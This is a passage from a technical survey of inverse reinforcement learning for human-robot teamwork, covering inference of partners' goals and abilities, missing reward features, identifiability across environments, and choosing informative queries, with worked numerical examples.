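The learner did well even without the true profile. The other profiles were an aimless agent, one that cared only about its own tasks and one that cared only about helping, and a mixture of these was apparently close enough to the true one. When the learner assumed that each rescuer believed the other had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights never settled, because no reward function could explain why someone would cooperate so well with such a partner.

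In these tests the rescuers knew each other's goals. Wu and colleagues then simulated rescuers who began unsure and learned about each other as they worked. The gaps were 2.6 for both, so the method could also reproduce the behaviour of a team whose members were still learning about each other.

The inferred rewards were less accurate. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating a victim and 0.03 for waiting, but the method inferred 0.26 and 0.23 when the true profile was among the candidates. A medic with the inferred preferences would behave much like the real one in this team, where the medic often has to wait for the explorer. In a team with two explorers, it might keep waiting unnecessarily.

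### Moves that nobody has seen

A newcomer may know the goal but not what its partner can do. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2025), using a board game in which two players move a shared token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can move the token only where their own walls allow. The players take turns, so a stuck agent needs to know where its human partner could move the token next.

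The agent keeps two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for every move $a$ from every square $x$. Its probability that the partner can make the move is

$$b(x,a)=\frac{\alpha(x,a)}{\alpha(x,a)+\beta(x,a)}$$

Both counts start at 1. When the partner makes a move, the agent adds $c^+$ to that move's $\alpha$. For every other move from that square, it adds a smaller amount, $c^-$, to $\beta$. With $c^+=1.8$ and $c^-=0.5$, for example, the probability rises from 50% to 74% for the partner's move and falls to 40% for each of the others.

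The two amounts differ because a move that the partner makes must be possible, while one they don't make may only be unattractive. Suppose the agent initially gives a move a probability $r$ of being possible, and a partner who could make it would choose it on a fraction $u$ of visits to that square. After $n$ visits without it,

$$P(\text{possible}\mid\text{never seen})=\frac{r(1-u)^n}{r(1-u)^n+1-r}$$

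With $r=0.5$, ten visits lower the probability to 10% if $u=0.2$, but only to 45% if the move leads away from the goal and $u=0.02$. Not seeing a move is therefore strong evidence only when the partner would have had a good reason to make it. Chen and colleagues use the same $c^-$ for every move, so their agent ignores this difference. Their agent is also too cautious about moves it has seen, because in a maze with fixed walls a single successful move proves that the passage is open.

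In one game with a person, the agent had identified the boundaries of a room in the partner's maze by step 100 and the general layout by step 620. Chen and colleagues also ran a study in which 18 students each played three games with each of three agents. The best agent, which took account of the path its partner asked it to follow, won 3 more of its 54 games than the second-best and 10 more than the third. All three agents used the same beliefs about the walls, so the study doesn't show how much those beliefs helped.

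### "Will not" and "cannot"

A teammate who never lifts a heavy drum onto its shelf may dislike the job or have a bad back. A reward function can represent the dislike, but an inability belongs in the transition model, where the teammate's attempt to lift the drum leaves it in place. A learner that assumes everyone can lift the drum will mistake a bad back for a dislike of the job.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart when more is at stake. Suppose the teammate can lift the drum but dislikes doing so by 3. On an ordinary day, when the robot can do it instead, they lift it 5% of the time. When the robot is away and leaving the drum on the floor would mean a loss of 6, they lift it 95% of the time. A teammate who can't lift it never does, so a single lift rules out that explanation. Seeing no lift on an ordinary day is almost equally likely under both explanations, but seeing none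 when the robot is away is 21 times as likely if the teammate can't lift the drum.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) infers a partner's abilities directly. It represents the partner by a list $c$, with a 1 for each ability the partner has and a 0 for each it lacks. If an action needs an ability that the partner lacks, the state stays the same. The learner draws 500 possible lists, plans how the whole team would behave under each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what the team did. Its estimate for each ability is the share of kept lists that include it. Abilities stay the same when the task changes, so the learner can combine evidence from several tasks and use it in the next.

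Action costs provide much of the information. In a simulated household, handling a plate has a cost of 1 for the person and 4 for the robot, so a sensible team would leave the plates to the person. If the robot carries them instead, its behaviour fits a sensible team plan only if the person can't carry them.

In the household setting, the learner had 20 abilities to estimate, and its estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. With a partner who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, the share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 5%. In a cooking game with ten abilities, the learner still had about 20% of them wrong after five tasks. It gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but in two cases out of three the partner corrected the robot about as often as before. There were many good ways to make each dish, and the learner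 couldn't tell from the partner's abilities which one they would choose.

The learner did worse with real people. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 cooking games by 15 people, each of whom played under three sets of restrictions. People seldom followed the single plan that the learner predicted, so it rejected nearly every list, including correct ones. An improved version generates up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any plan resembles the person's behaviour. Under the three sets of restrictions, this reduced the share of wrong abilities from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39% and from 46% to 27%.

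That is a large improvement on the original method, but not on simply assuming that everyone can do everything. The first and third sets each removed three of the ten abilities, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them.

The method also distinguishes what the partner cannot do from what they will not do only by assuming that the partner's preferences are known, with the shared goal and the cost of every action fixed in advance. If the person in the household hates touching dirty plates, but the listed cost of 1 doesn't reflect this, the learner will conclude that they are unable to pick one up. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest inferring abilities and preferences together, which would bring back the ambiguity that fixing the costs removed. The learner would then need to see the person in situations where avoiding the plates had a high cost.

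## When the learner's list of relevant features is incomplete

Like the StarCraft newcomer, any learner that treats reward as a weighted sum of features needs a list of the things an agent might care about. The designer may have omitted something that people care about from that list.

### A push about the laptop

A robot arm carries a mug across a bench, and its straightest path passes over a teammate's laptop. The teammate wants the mug to stay low and away from the laptop. The robot has a feature for height but none for the laptop. It plans by minimising a penalty (a negative reward), and its weight on height is already correct, at 1 per decimetre.

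The teammate pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. A standard rule for learning from such corrections compares the features of the corrected path, $\Phi(x_D)$, with those of the planned path, $\Phi(x_R)$, and shifts the weights $\theta$ so that the corrected path becomes cheaper:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\big[\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big]$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and the mug rises by 0.2 decimetres as the arm swings sideways. The robot lowers its weight on height by 0.1. Because it has learned nothing about the laptop, the robot passes over it again on the next trip, and the teammate pushes again. After ten pushes the weight on height is zero, and after twenty it is −1, the exact reverse of the teammate's preference.

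If the laptop had been on the list, the pushes would soon have stopped. Suppose the laptop feature is 1 for a path over the laptop and 0 for a path round it, and going round carries a penalty of 1. Each push would have raised the laptop feature's weight by 0.5, so after three pushes the robot would have gone round without being pushed. Its weight on height would have stayed at 0.7.

### Measuring how well the list explains the input

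In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the robot considers whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which one is. Most IRL methods fix the rationality coefficient $\beta$ in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the weights. After a demonstration $x$, its new belief is

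$$b'(\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar x}e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\bar x)}}\;b(\theta,\beta)$$

where the sum runs over possible paths $\bar x$. The weights must have length 1, so that only $\beta$ sets the scale. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, a high $\beta$ becomes likely. If none does, the belief moves to low values of $\beta$, much as a library of tasks with a "something else" entry can shift its probability there.

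Suppose a teammate who cares only about the laptop gives ten demonstrations, of which six happen to stay low and four go high. A robot whose only feature is height, with $\beta$ fixed at 3 and a height difference of 1, would calculate odds of about 400 to one that the teammate prefers low paths to high ones. After 100 demonstrations in the same proportion, the odds would be about $10^{26}$ to one. If the robot also considered $\beta=0$, which makes height irrelevant to the choice, it would find the first ten demonstrations about 260 times more likely under that value than under a strong preference for low paths ($\beta=3$).

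This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from the person's effort:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is how much people mind effort. A person who wants the mug lower should push mostly downwards. If they push down with force 10 and stray sideways with force 1, the difference in the denominator is 1. If they push sideways with force 10 and lift the arm with force 1, the difference is 100, because a push of 1 would have achieved the same change in height. The second estimate is therefore 100 times lower.

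The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the correction concerns a listed feature (also taking into account how much the features changed), and scales its update accordingly:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,p\,\big[\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big]$$

With $p=0.05$, twenty pushes about the laptop would lower the weight on height by 0.1 instead of 2. The weight still drifts in the wrong direction, but slowly. The robot also keeps crossing the laptop, because learning less from a correction doesn't help it work out what the person wanted.

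### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for distance from the person, and it spread its belief over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of $\beta$.

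When the starting position changed, some people's paths led away from the laptop as well as from their bodies, and the robot became mistakenly confident that these people were protecting the laptop. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the list of features is complete. Other people's paths avoided their bodies without regard to the laptop, and these demonstrations left the robot with low confidence, so varied behaviour can expose the error.

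For corrections, the researchers first recorded single pushes from 12 other people. The estimate $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting ($p=0.0017$). The researchers also used these recordings to relate $\hat\beta$ to the probability that a push concerns a listed feature. This step requires knowing what each person was trying to correct.

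They then ran a study in which 12 participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle while the robot learned. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up closer to the desired path than one with a fixed $\beta$ ($p=0.001$). When the feature was on the list, there was no significant difference ($p=0.9991$), so the caution did no measurable harm. Participants reported less unwanted learning ($p=0.0046$), but they didn't report that the robot understood or performed the task significantly better. This is to be expected, since the method protects the existing weights but doesn't add the missing feature. The experimenters told participants what to want, and the tasks involved only a few features.

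### A missing feature or a clumsy person

A teammate who wants the mug low but handles the arm badly could also produce six low paths and four high ones. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong list of features from a wrong model of how people act.

In one of their tests, a feature on the robot's list looked like a missing one. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as a poor attempt. A single demonstration left it uncertain about what they wanted, but all 12 together indicated the right weights.

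The direction of the unexplained effort might help separate the two cases. A clumsy person's stray pushes should vary in direction, whereas someone protecting a laptop pushes the same way in the same place. But $\hat\beta$ measures only how much effort the listed features fail to explain, not its direction. Even direction wouldn't be conclusive, since a person can have a consistent bad habit.

Adding many features in advance makes it more likely that some reward built from them will fit any one demonstration by accident. The robot then needs more varied data to detect that its list is still incomplete.

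### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects a poor fit can ask for help. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that does this whenever $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. The method, feature expansive reward learning (FERL), uses feature traces, which *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced. A feature trace is a demonstration of a single feature instead of the whole task. To teach closeness to the laptop, the teammate places the arm directly above it and then draws the arm away until the distance seems comfortable.

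The teammate doesn't have to put a number on any position. The robot assumes only that the feature's value falls steadily along the trace, and it trains a neural network $\phi$ to reproduce that order. The network's probability that state $s$ has a higher value than state $s'$ is

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which $s$ came before $s'$. A trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, contains 465 such pairs, so ten such traces contain 4,650. A second part of the training moves the starting values of all traces toward the same high value and their ending values toward the same low one. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and updates the weights.

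On a real robot arm, an expert taught simple features, such as height above the table, with as few as four traces, but more complicated features needed more. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues report results for training on one or the other. A person therefore still had to decide whether positions or orientations were relevant.

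Twelve novices also taught three features, using a mouse and a simulated arm because of the pandemic. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's ($p=0.096$). All 12 had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which features to teach. In real use, the teammate would have to work out which features the robot was missing.

The learned features helped most when the robot lacked only one. In that case, FERL produced more accurate rewards than a deep IRL method that learned from whole demonstrations. This held even when novices had taught FERL's feature in simulation and the deep IRL method had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot started with no features and had to combine several that novices had taught, FERL had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know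 how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

### Learning without a preset list

Another option is to drop the list and have a neural network assign a reward directly to each state. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains such a network on demonstrations, corrections and preferences by treating all three as comparisons. To predict which of two paths a person prefers, the robot uses FERL's formula for pairs of states, with each path's total reward in place of the feature's value.

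When a person demonstrates a path, the robot makes slightly distorted copies of it and learns to score the demonstration above them. When a person corrects part of the robot's motion, the robot learns to score the correction above both the motion it replaced and distorted copies of the correction. When a person ranks two of the robot's own paths, the robot learns to score them in the same order.

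Mehta and Losey compared this unified method, which has no preset features, with DemPref, which infers weights on known features from demonstrations and preferences. They simulated 500 people who cared to different degrees about a robot's height above a table and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then made ten choices between pairs of paths. When DemPref had all three features, it did better than the unified method. When one was missing, its paths got worse as it received more preferences, and they ended up worse than the unified method's. As with the pushes about the laptop, DemPref treated each answer as information about the features it had.

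A second comparison used demonstrations and corrections from ten simulated people teaching a real robot arm. When every feature was known, FERL and a method that assumed its feature list was complete both matched or beat the unified method. When one feature was missing, the unified method beat FERL on all three tasks, even though FERL had received ten extra traces to learn that feature. The unified method also beat the other method on two tasks, with no significant difference on the third. FERL had beaten deep IRL, but deep IRL learned only from demonstrations.

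In a study with 15 people, five for each of three tasks, the unified method learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences per person. On the task that involved keeping away from the person, it did significantly better than all three comparison methods, none of which had preset features. On the other two tasks, it did significantly better than two of the three.

The method assumes that the person could have chosen the distorted copies. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach across a table, so all their demonstrations stop partway. The network would learn that stopping there was better than going a little further. Mehta and Losey suggest that the person's preferences between complete paths might correct this.

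Even without a feature list, someone still has to decide what to measure. The network's input is the robot's position and the positions of objects around it. If the input omits the laptop's position, the network can't learn to avoid the laptop wherever someone puts it.

### Masked IRL

A network given more measurements may rely on the wrong ones. If the laptop always sits to the teammate's left during demonstrations, the demonstrations are equally consistent with a dislike of the laptop and a dislike of the teammate's left side. *Masked IRL*, an MIT project (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), uses what the person says to choose between such explanations.

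Masked IRL first clarifies the instruction. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) gives the example of a robot bringing coffee to someone on a video call, who wants it to avoid both them and the laptop. The instruction "stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid. Masked IRL gives the language model GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. GPT-5 then generates an instruction that would explain why the two paths differ, such as "stay away from the laptop". It can generate more than one if the demonstration avoids several things.

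Another model, GPT-4o, then decides which parts of the state matter for the clarified instruction. In the experiments, the state had 19 numbers, which described the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. For each number $j$, the model outputs a mask $m_j$, which is 1 if the number is relevant and 0 if not. The reward network trains on the usual IRL objective plus a penalty:

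$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\sum_{s}\;\sum_{j:\,m_j=0}\big|r_\theta(s,\ell)-r_\theta(\tilde s_j,\ell)\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $\tilde s_j$ is the state with random noise added to number $j$, and the second sum covers only the numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant. The penalty applies whenever changing one of these numbers changes the reward. Strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty if the mask is wrong. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a mistake in the mask would then completely hide a number that matters.

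Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that hands over a mug. Their simulated people could want the mug near to or far from the table, the laptop, the person's body and the person's face, and could care about its tilt. Each of these five features could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives $3^5-1=242$ possible preferences, excluding the case where all five are irrelevant. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed on average up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL. Setting the masked-out numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as demonstrations accumulated.

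They then removed either the object or the relation from simple instructions, leaving "stay close" or "table". GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurate the masks were.

| Instruction given to the mask model | Share of selected numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
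| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction helped mostly by making the mask remove more irrelevant numbers. The mask also missed a slightly larger share of the relevant ones, presumably because a wrong clarification points to the wrong object. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better path 21.4% more often than the network without masks or clarification. That result used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a robot that queried GPT-5 only once might do worse.

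For a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded paths for preferences not seen in training, and measured the loss from choosing a path worse than the best available. Compared with the network without masks, Masked IRL reduced this loss by 44.8% with the language model's masks and by 59.4% with perfect ones. Mask errors therefore reduced the gain. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge these errors as a limitation and note that their tasks were fairly constrained.

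Some of the designer's work also shifted to writing the prompts, which listed the objects in the scene and explained how to measure distance from bulky ones. The masks can only select from the 19 numbers, so if the teammate says "mind the drawings" and the state doesn't record where the drawings are, the language model can interpret the instruction correctly and still have no relevant number to select.

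## Choosing environments and questions that resolve the ambiguity

Even a robot that measures everything relevant can find several rewards that fit the behaviour it observes. In the paint example, three different sets of preferences explained the same use of the long route. They led to different behaviour only after someone waxed the floor, which raised the spill probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The robot would learn more about the teammate's preferences from a few dozen trips over the waxed floor than from years of trips over the unwaxed floor.

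### Two environments instead of one

The wrong rewards that fit one environment have the form $R+\gamma\sum T h-h$, where $h$ can assign any number to each state. A second environment has the same kind of family, with its own transitions $T'$ and its own function $h'$. A wrong reward fits the behaviour in both only if it belongs to both families, which requires

$$h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')=h'(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)\,h'(s')$$

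for every state and action. On the seven-by-seven grid with four actions, that is 196 equations in 98 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the only solutions are constant functions, which add the same amount to every reward and so change nothing. More data from the first environment would add no equations.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two such environments determine a softmax agent's reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The learner has to know both transition models, both discount factors and $\beta$, and the reward has to be the same in both environments. When observing a team, it is therefore safer to watch one person in two environments than two people who may want different things.

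In the original two-route problem, the robot didn't know the teammate's spill probability and could learn only that $qw=3$. Suppose it also watches the teammate on a floor where both know that paint spills on 5% of crossings, and the teammate takes the short route 38% of the time. The log-odds of −0.5 must equal $1-0.05w$, so $w=30$, and $q$ on the ridged floor must be 0.1.

### Transfer without full identification

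Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and checks that its rank is one less than the number of unknowns, which would be 97 for the grid. Randomly generated environments passed in all 100 trials.

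Real environments often fail to reveal the full reward because they contain things that nobody's actions affect. A teammate may hate rain, but it rains just as often whatever they do, so the dislike never favours one action over another, and watching them in any number of climates would not reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

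A robot that helps with the paint doesn't need to know how its teammate feels about rain unless someone proposes a roof over the yard. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when the rewards that fit a person's behaviour in two environments all give the right behaviour in a third. They do exactly when watching the person in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a 400-state grid where a random wind pushes the agent. They observed experts who each acted under a different wind pattern, and experts beyond the fourth added nothing. The inferred reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the correct policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm whose productivity varies by itself, they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, and two environments were then enough to identify it exactly.

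### How different the environments need to be

The rank test assumes that the learner knows each policy exactly. When the learner has only a finite record of behaviour, two environments can pass the test and still be nearly useless for inferring preferences. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the agent wants to be in state 1. In one environment its actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect. The pair passes the test, but an agent that wanted state 0 would behave almost identically to this one in both environments. A learner could therefore infer the reversed preference, then fail badly in a third environment where actions do determine the next state.

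Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with angles. In each environment, certain changes to the reward can't be detected from behaviour. The angles measure how far the undetectable changes in one environment are from those in the other, ignoring constants. If the angles are wide enough, a reward that nearly explains the behaviour in both environments transfers to an environment with any transitions. They also give conditions under which a reward from a single environment transfers to slightly altered versions of it. This is possible because they limit the size of the rewards, so $h$ can't be arbitrarily large.

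An estimate can still be imprecise when the environments differ greatly. Suppose the robot has watched 1,000 trips on the ridged floor, knows that $q=0.1$ there, and can watch 1,000 more on a second floor. To separate the spill penalty from any dislike of the short route itself, it divides the change in log-odds by the change in spill probability.

| Spill probability on the second floor | Share of trips by the short route | Standard error of the penalty (true value 30) |
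|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 9% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 4 |
| 0 | 73% | 1.2 |

The last two floors differ from the ridged one by the same amount. But the teammate crosses the waxed floor only about seven times in 1,000 trips, which is too few for the robot to measure their reluctance well, whereas on a level floor they use both routes often.

### Choosing where to watch

A learner that can choose its environments should therefore choose them carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a learner that can design environments freely needs only a small number of them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a method that picks environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst, but gave no guarantee of how many demonstrations the method needs.

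In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues supply one. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and knows the transitions in each. The expert follows a softmax policy with a known $\beta$, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the environments in turn, collects demonstrations in each, and estimates $\theta$.
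2. In the active phase, it repeatedly picks the environment that promises the most new information, collects demonstrations there, and updates its estimate.

To measure information, the learner computes a matrix $\mathcal H_P$ for each environment $P$, which describes how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly. Adding up the matrices for all the demonstrations so far gives $\mathcal H_k$. The gain from another visit to $P$ is

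$$g_k(P)=\big\|\mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\big\|$$

where the norm is the largest eigenvalue (and a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse if necessary). The gain is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on combinations of weights about which the learner still knows little.

After one trip on each floor, the gains are 0.97 for the level floor, 0.80 for the ridged floor and 0.22 for the waxed floor. The learner picks the level floor, whose gain then falls to 0.49, so it picks the ridged floor next. If its estimates are about right, it will keep switching between these two and never return to the waxed floor.

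Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss from using the inferred reward in any environment $P$, including one that was not on the list, is with high probability at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent combinations of weights that the listed environments can reveal, $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects the noise in the expert's behaviour, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't depend on the length of the list. The second contains $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how far behaviour in $P$ depends on combinations that no listed environment reveals. It is zero for environments on the list, and more demonstrations can't reduce it. If paint spilled equally often on every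 available floor, for example, no amount of watching would prepare the robot for a floor where it spilled more.

The guarantee requires a warm-up that is long enough but takes up no more than half of the rounds. The necessary length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the rounds in their experiments. They also tested a version with no warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In a set of 100 random mazes, that version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations collected by visiting the mazes in turn, the largest saving they report. The version with a warm-up needed about 60.

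After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss on 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 without a warm-up and 0.14 with one. It was 0.17 for the 2022 method, 0.20 for taking environments in turn, and 0.24 for staying in one. These figures are for a training list where some environments were much more alike than others. Choosing actively helped only a little when all the environments were equally different, and didn't help at all when they were equivalent. The experts were simulated softmax agents in small environments, so the tests don't show how much the method would help with people.

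The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. A workshop robot could learn something similar by watching what its teammate does when there is no paint to carry.

### When the team can't change its environment

Few teams can replace a floor to find out what a colleague wants. But Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) point out in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that a robot that shares a task is already part of its partner's environment. The robot can therefore change that environment by changing its own behaviour. For example, if it walks beside the teammate and holds the tub steady, the ridged floor becomes as safe as a level one.

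In the setting Kleine Büning and colleagues study, the robot announces its policy at the start of each episode and the partner responds. They prove that if the robot could create any transitions it liked, an optimal partner's response to a single well-chosen policy would determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant. Most robots have far less influence over transitions. Kleine Büning and colleagues also give a method for optimal partners that doesn't require separate experiments. The robot picks a reward that fits all the responses so far and acts as if it were correct. If that leads to poor teamwork, the partner's response may rule the reward out.

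They tested the idea on a cart in a seven-by-seven grid of locked doors. The robot could open two doors at a time, and only its simulated partner knew where the three rewards were. With a softmax partner, running more episodes with the same robot policy improved the robot's estimate, but running them with new policies improved it much more.

The robot can also change what the teammate believes. If it measures the spill rate and the teammate accepts the figure, the teammate will choose as if they were on a new floor, and the robot will know which spill probability they are using.

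### Which question to ask

A robot can also ask. In a preference query, it shows two clips of behaviour and the person picks the better one. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rank possible queries by expected information gain. For a query $Q$ with answer $y$,

$$I(w;y\mid Q)=H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb E_w\big[H(y\mid w,Q)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the preferences they might have. A good query is one where the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy.

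Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a spill penalty of 6 and a spill penalty of 30. It shows the teammate a quick trip on which paint spills and someone mops it up, and a slower trip with no spill. The delay is in units of the usual time saving.

| Delay in the slower clip | Chance of preferring the quick clip if the penalty is 6 | Chance if it is 30 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
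| 7 | 73% | Almost 0% | 0.53 bits |
| 18 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 1 bit |
| 60 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0 bits |

Two identical clips would also have an information gain of zero, even though the robot couldn't predict which one the person would choose. An older criterion, volume removal, gives identical clips the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres a second, and asks someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Robots that chose questions by information gain learned faster in simulation, and people found the questions easier.

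### Questions about what the demonstrations left out

People who demonstrate a task rarely attend equally to everything they care about. Someone showing a robot how to move a mug may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and let it pass close to their own face. The robot may then infer that they don't mind. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses queries to correct such errors.

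Their robot first sorts its features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what the task involves. It keeps the inferred weights for features the person demonstrated well, replaces those for relevant but neglected features with a flat prior, and assumes weights near zero for irrelevant features. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so ranking queries by information gain selects questions about them. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those.

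In simulation, the new prior improved the reward from the robot's chosen paths by an average of 13% after five queries, compared with a prior taken directly from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanation each improved the result after ten queries ($p<0.001$ for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct grouping of features. In simulation, where the robot had to work out the grouping itself, it started at a disadvantage if it discarded a correct weight.

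Explanations made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But when the simulated person had neglected only one feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The method also needs the right features on its list. If nothing on the list represents a laptop, for example, the method can't generate queries about it.

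### What a question costs

Someone carrying a tub of paint may not want to compare clips, so a robot needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from each query's information gain, and prove that a robot that chooses queries this way should stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that this rule stopped at nearly the best moment in four simulated tasks. Using the rule requires deciding how much a bit of information is worth, which depends on what the robot would do with it. For example, a precise estimate of the spill penalty is worth little on a day when the short route is closed.

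*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares the costs of acting and asking directly. A robot has to repair a fault, and its diagnosis is right with probability $p$. In the worked example, a repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The expected costs are then

$$\text{act: } 11-10p\qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 6-1.5p$$

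A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask a question, because the expected loss is 5.4 from asking and 7 from acting. At 80% it should act, because the expected loss is 3 from acting and 4.8 from asking. The break-even point is 59%. It rises to 82% if the question itself adds a loss of only 1, and if the question adds 10, the robot should never ask. The same comparison works when the robot is unsure about a preference, such as whether a teammate minds spills, rather than a diagnosis.

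The timing of questions also matters. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) assigns a high penalty to interrupting just after it has asked something, and the penalty then falls steadily to a minimum. It asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the current penalty. This prevents a string of questions, but the rule compares the penalty with all of the robot's uncertainty, even though one answer may remove only a little of it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a system that asks only about uncertainty that would affect the plan. In a separate, silent mode, it infers the person's goal from where they move and which way they face. In tests with simulated robots and real drones, the questioning mode reduced the burden of interaction by 51.9%, and the silent mode shortened the task by 25.4%.

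### Answers based on false beliefs

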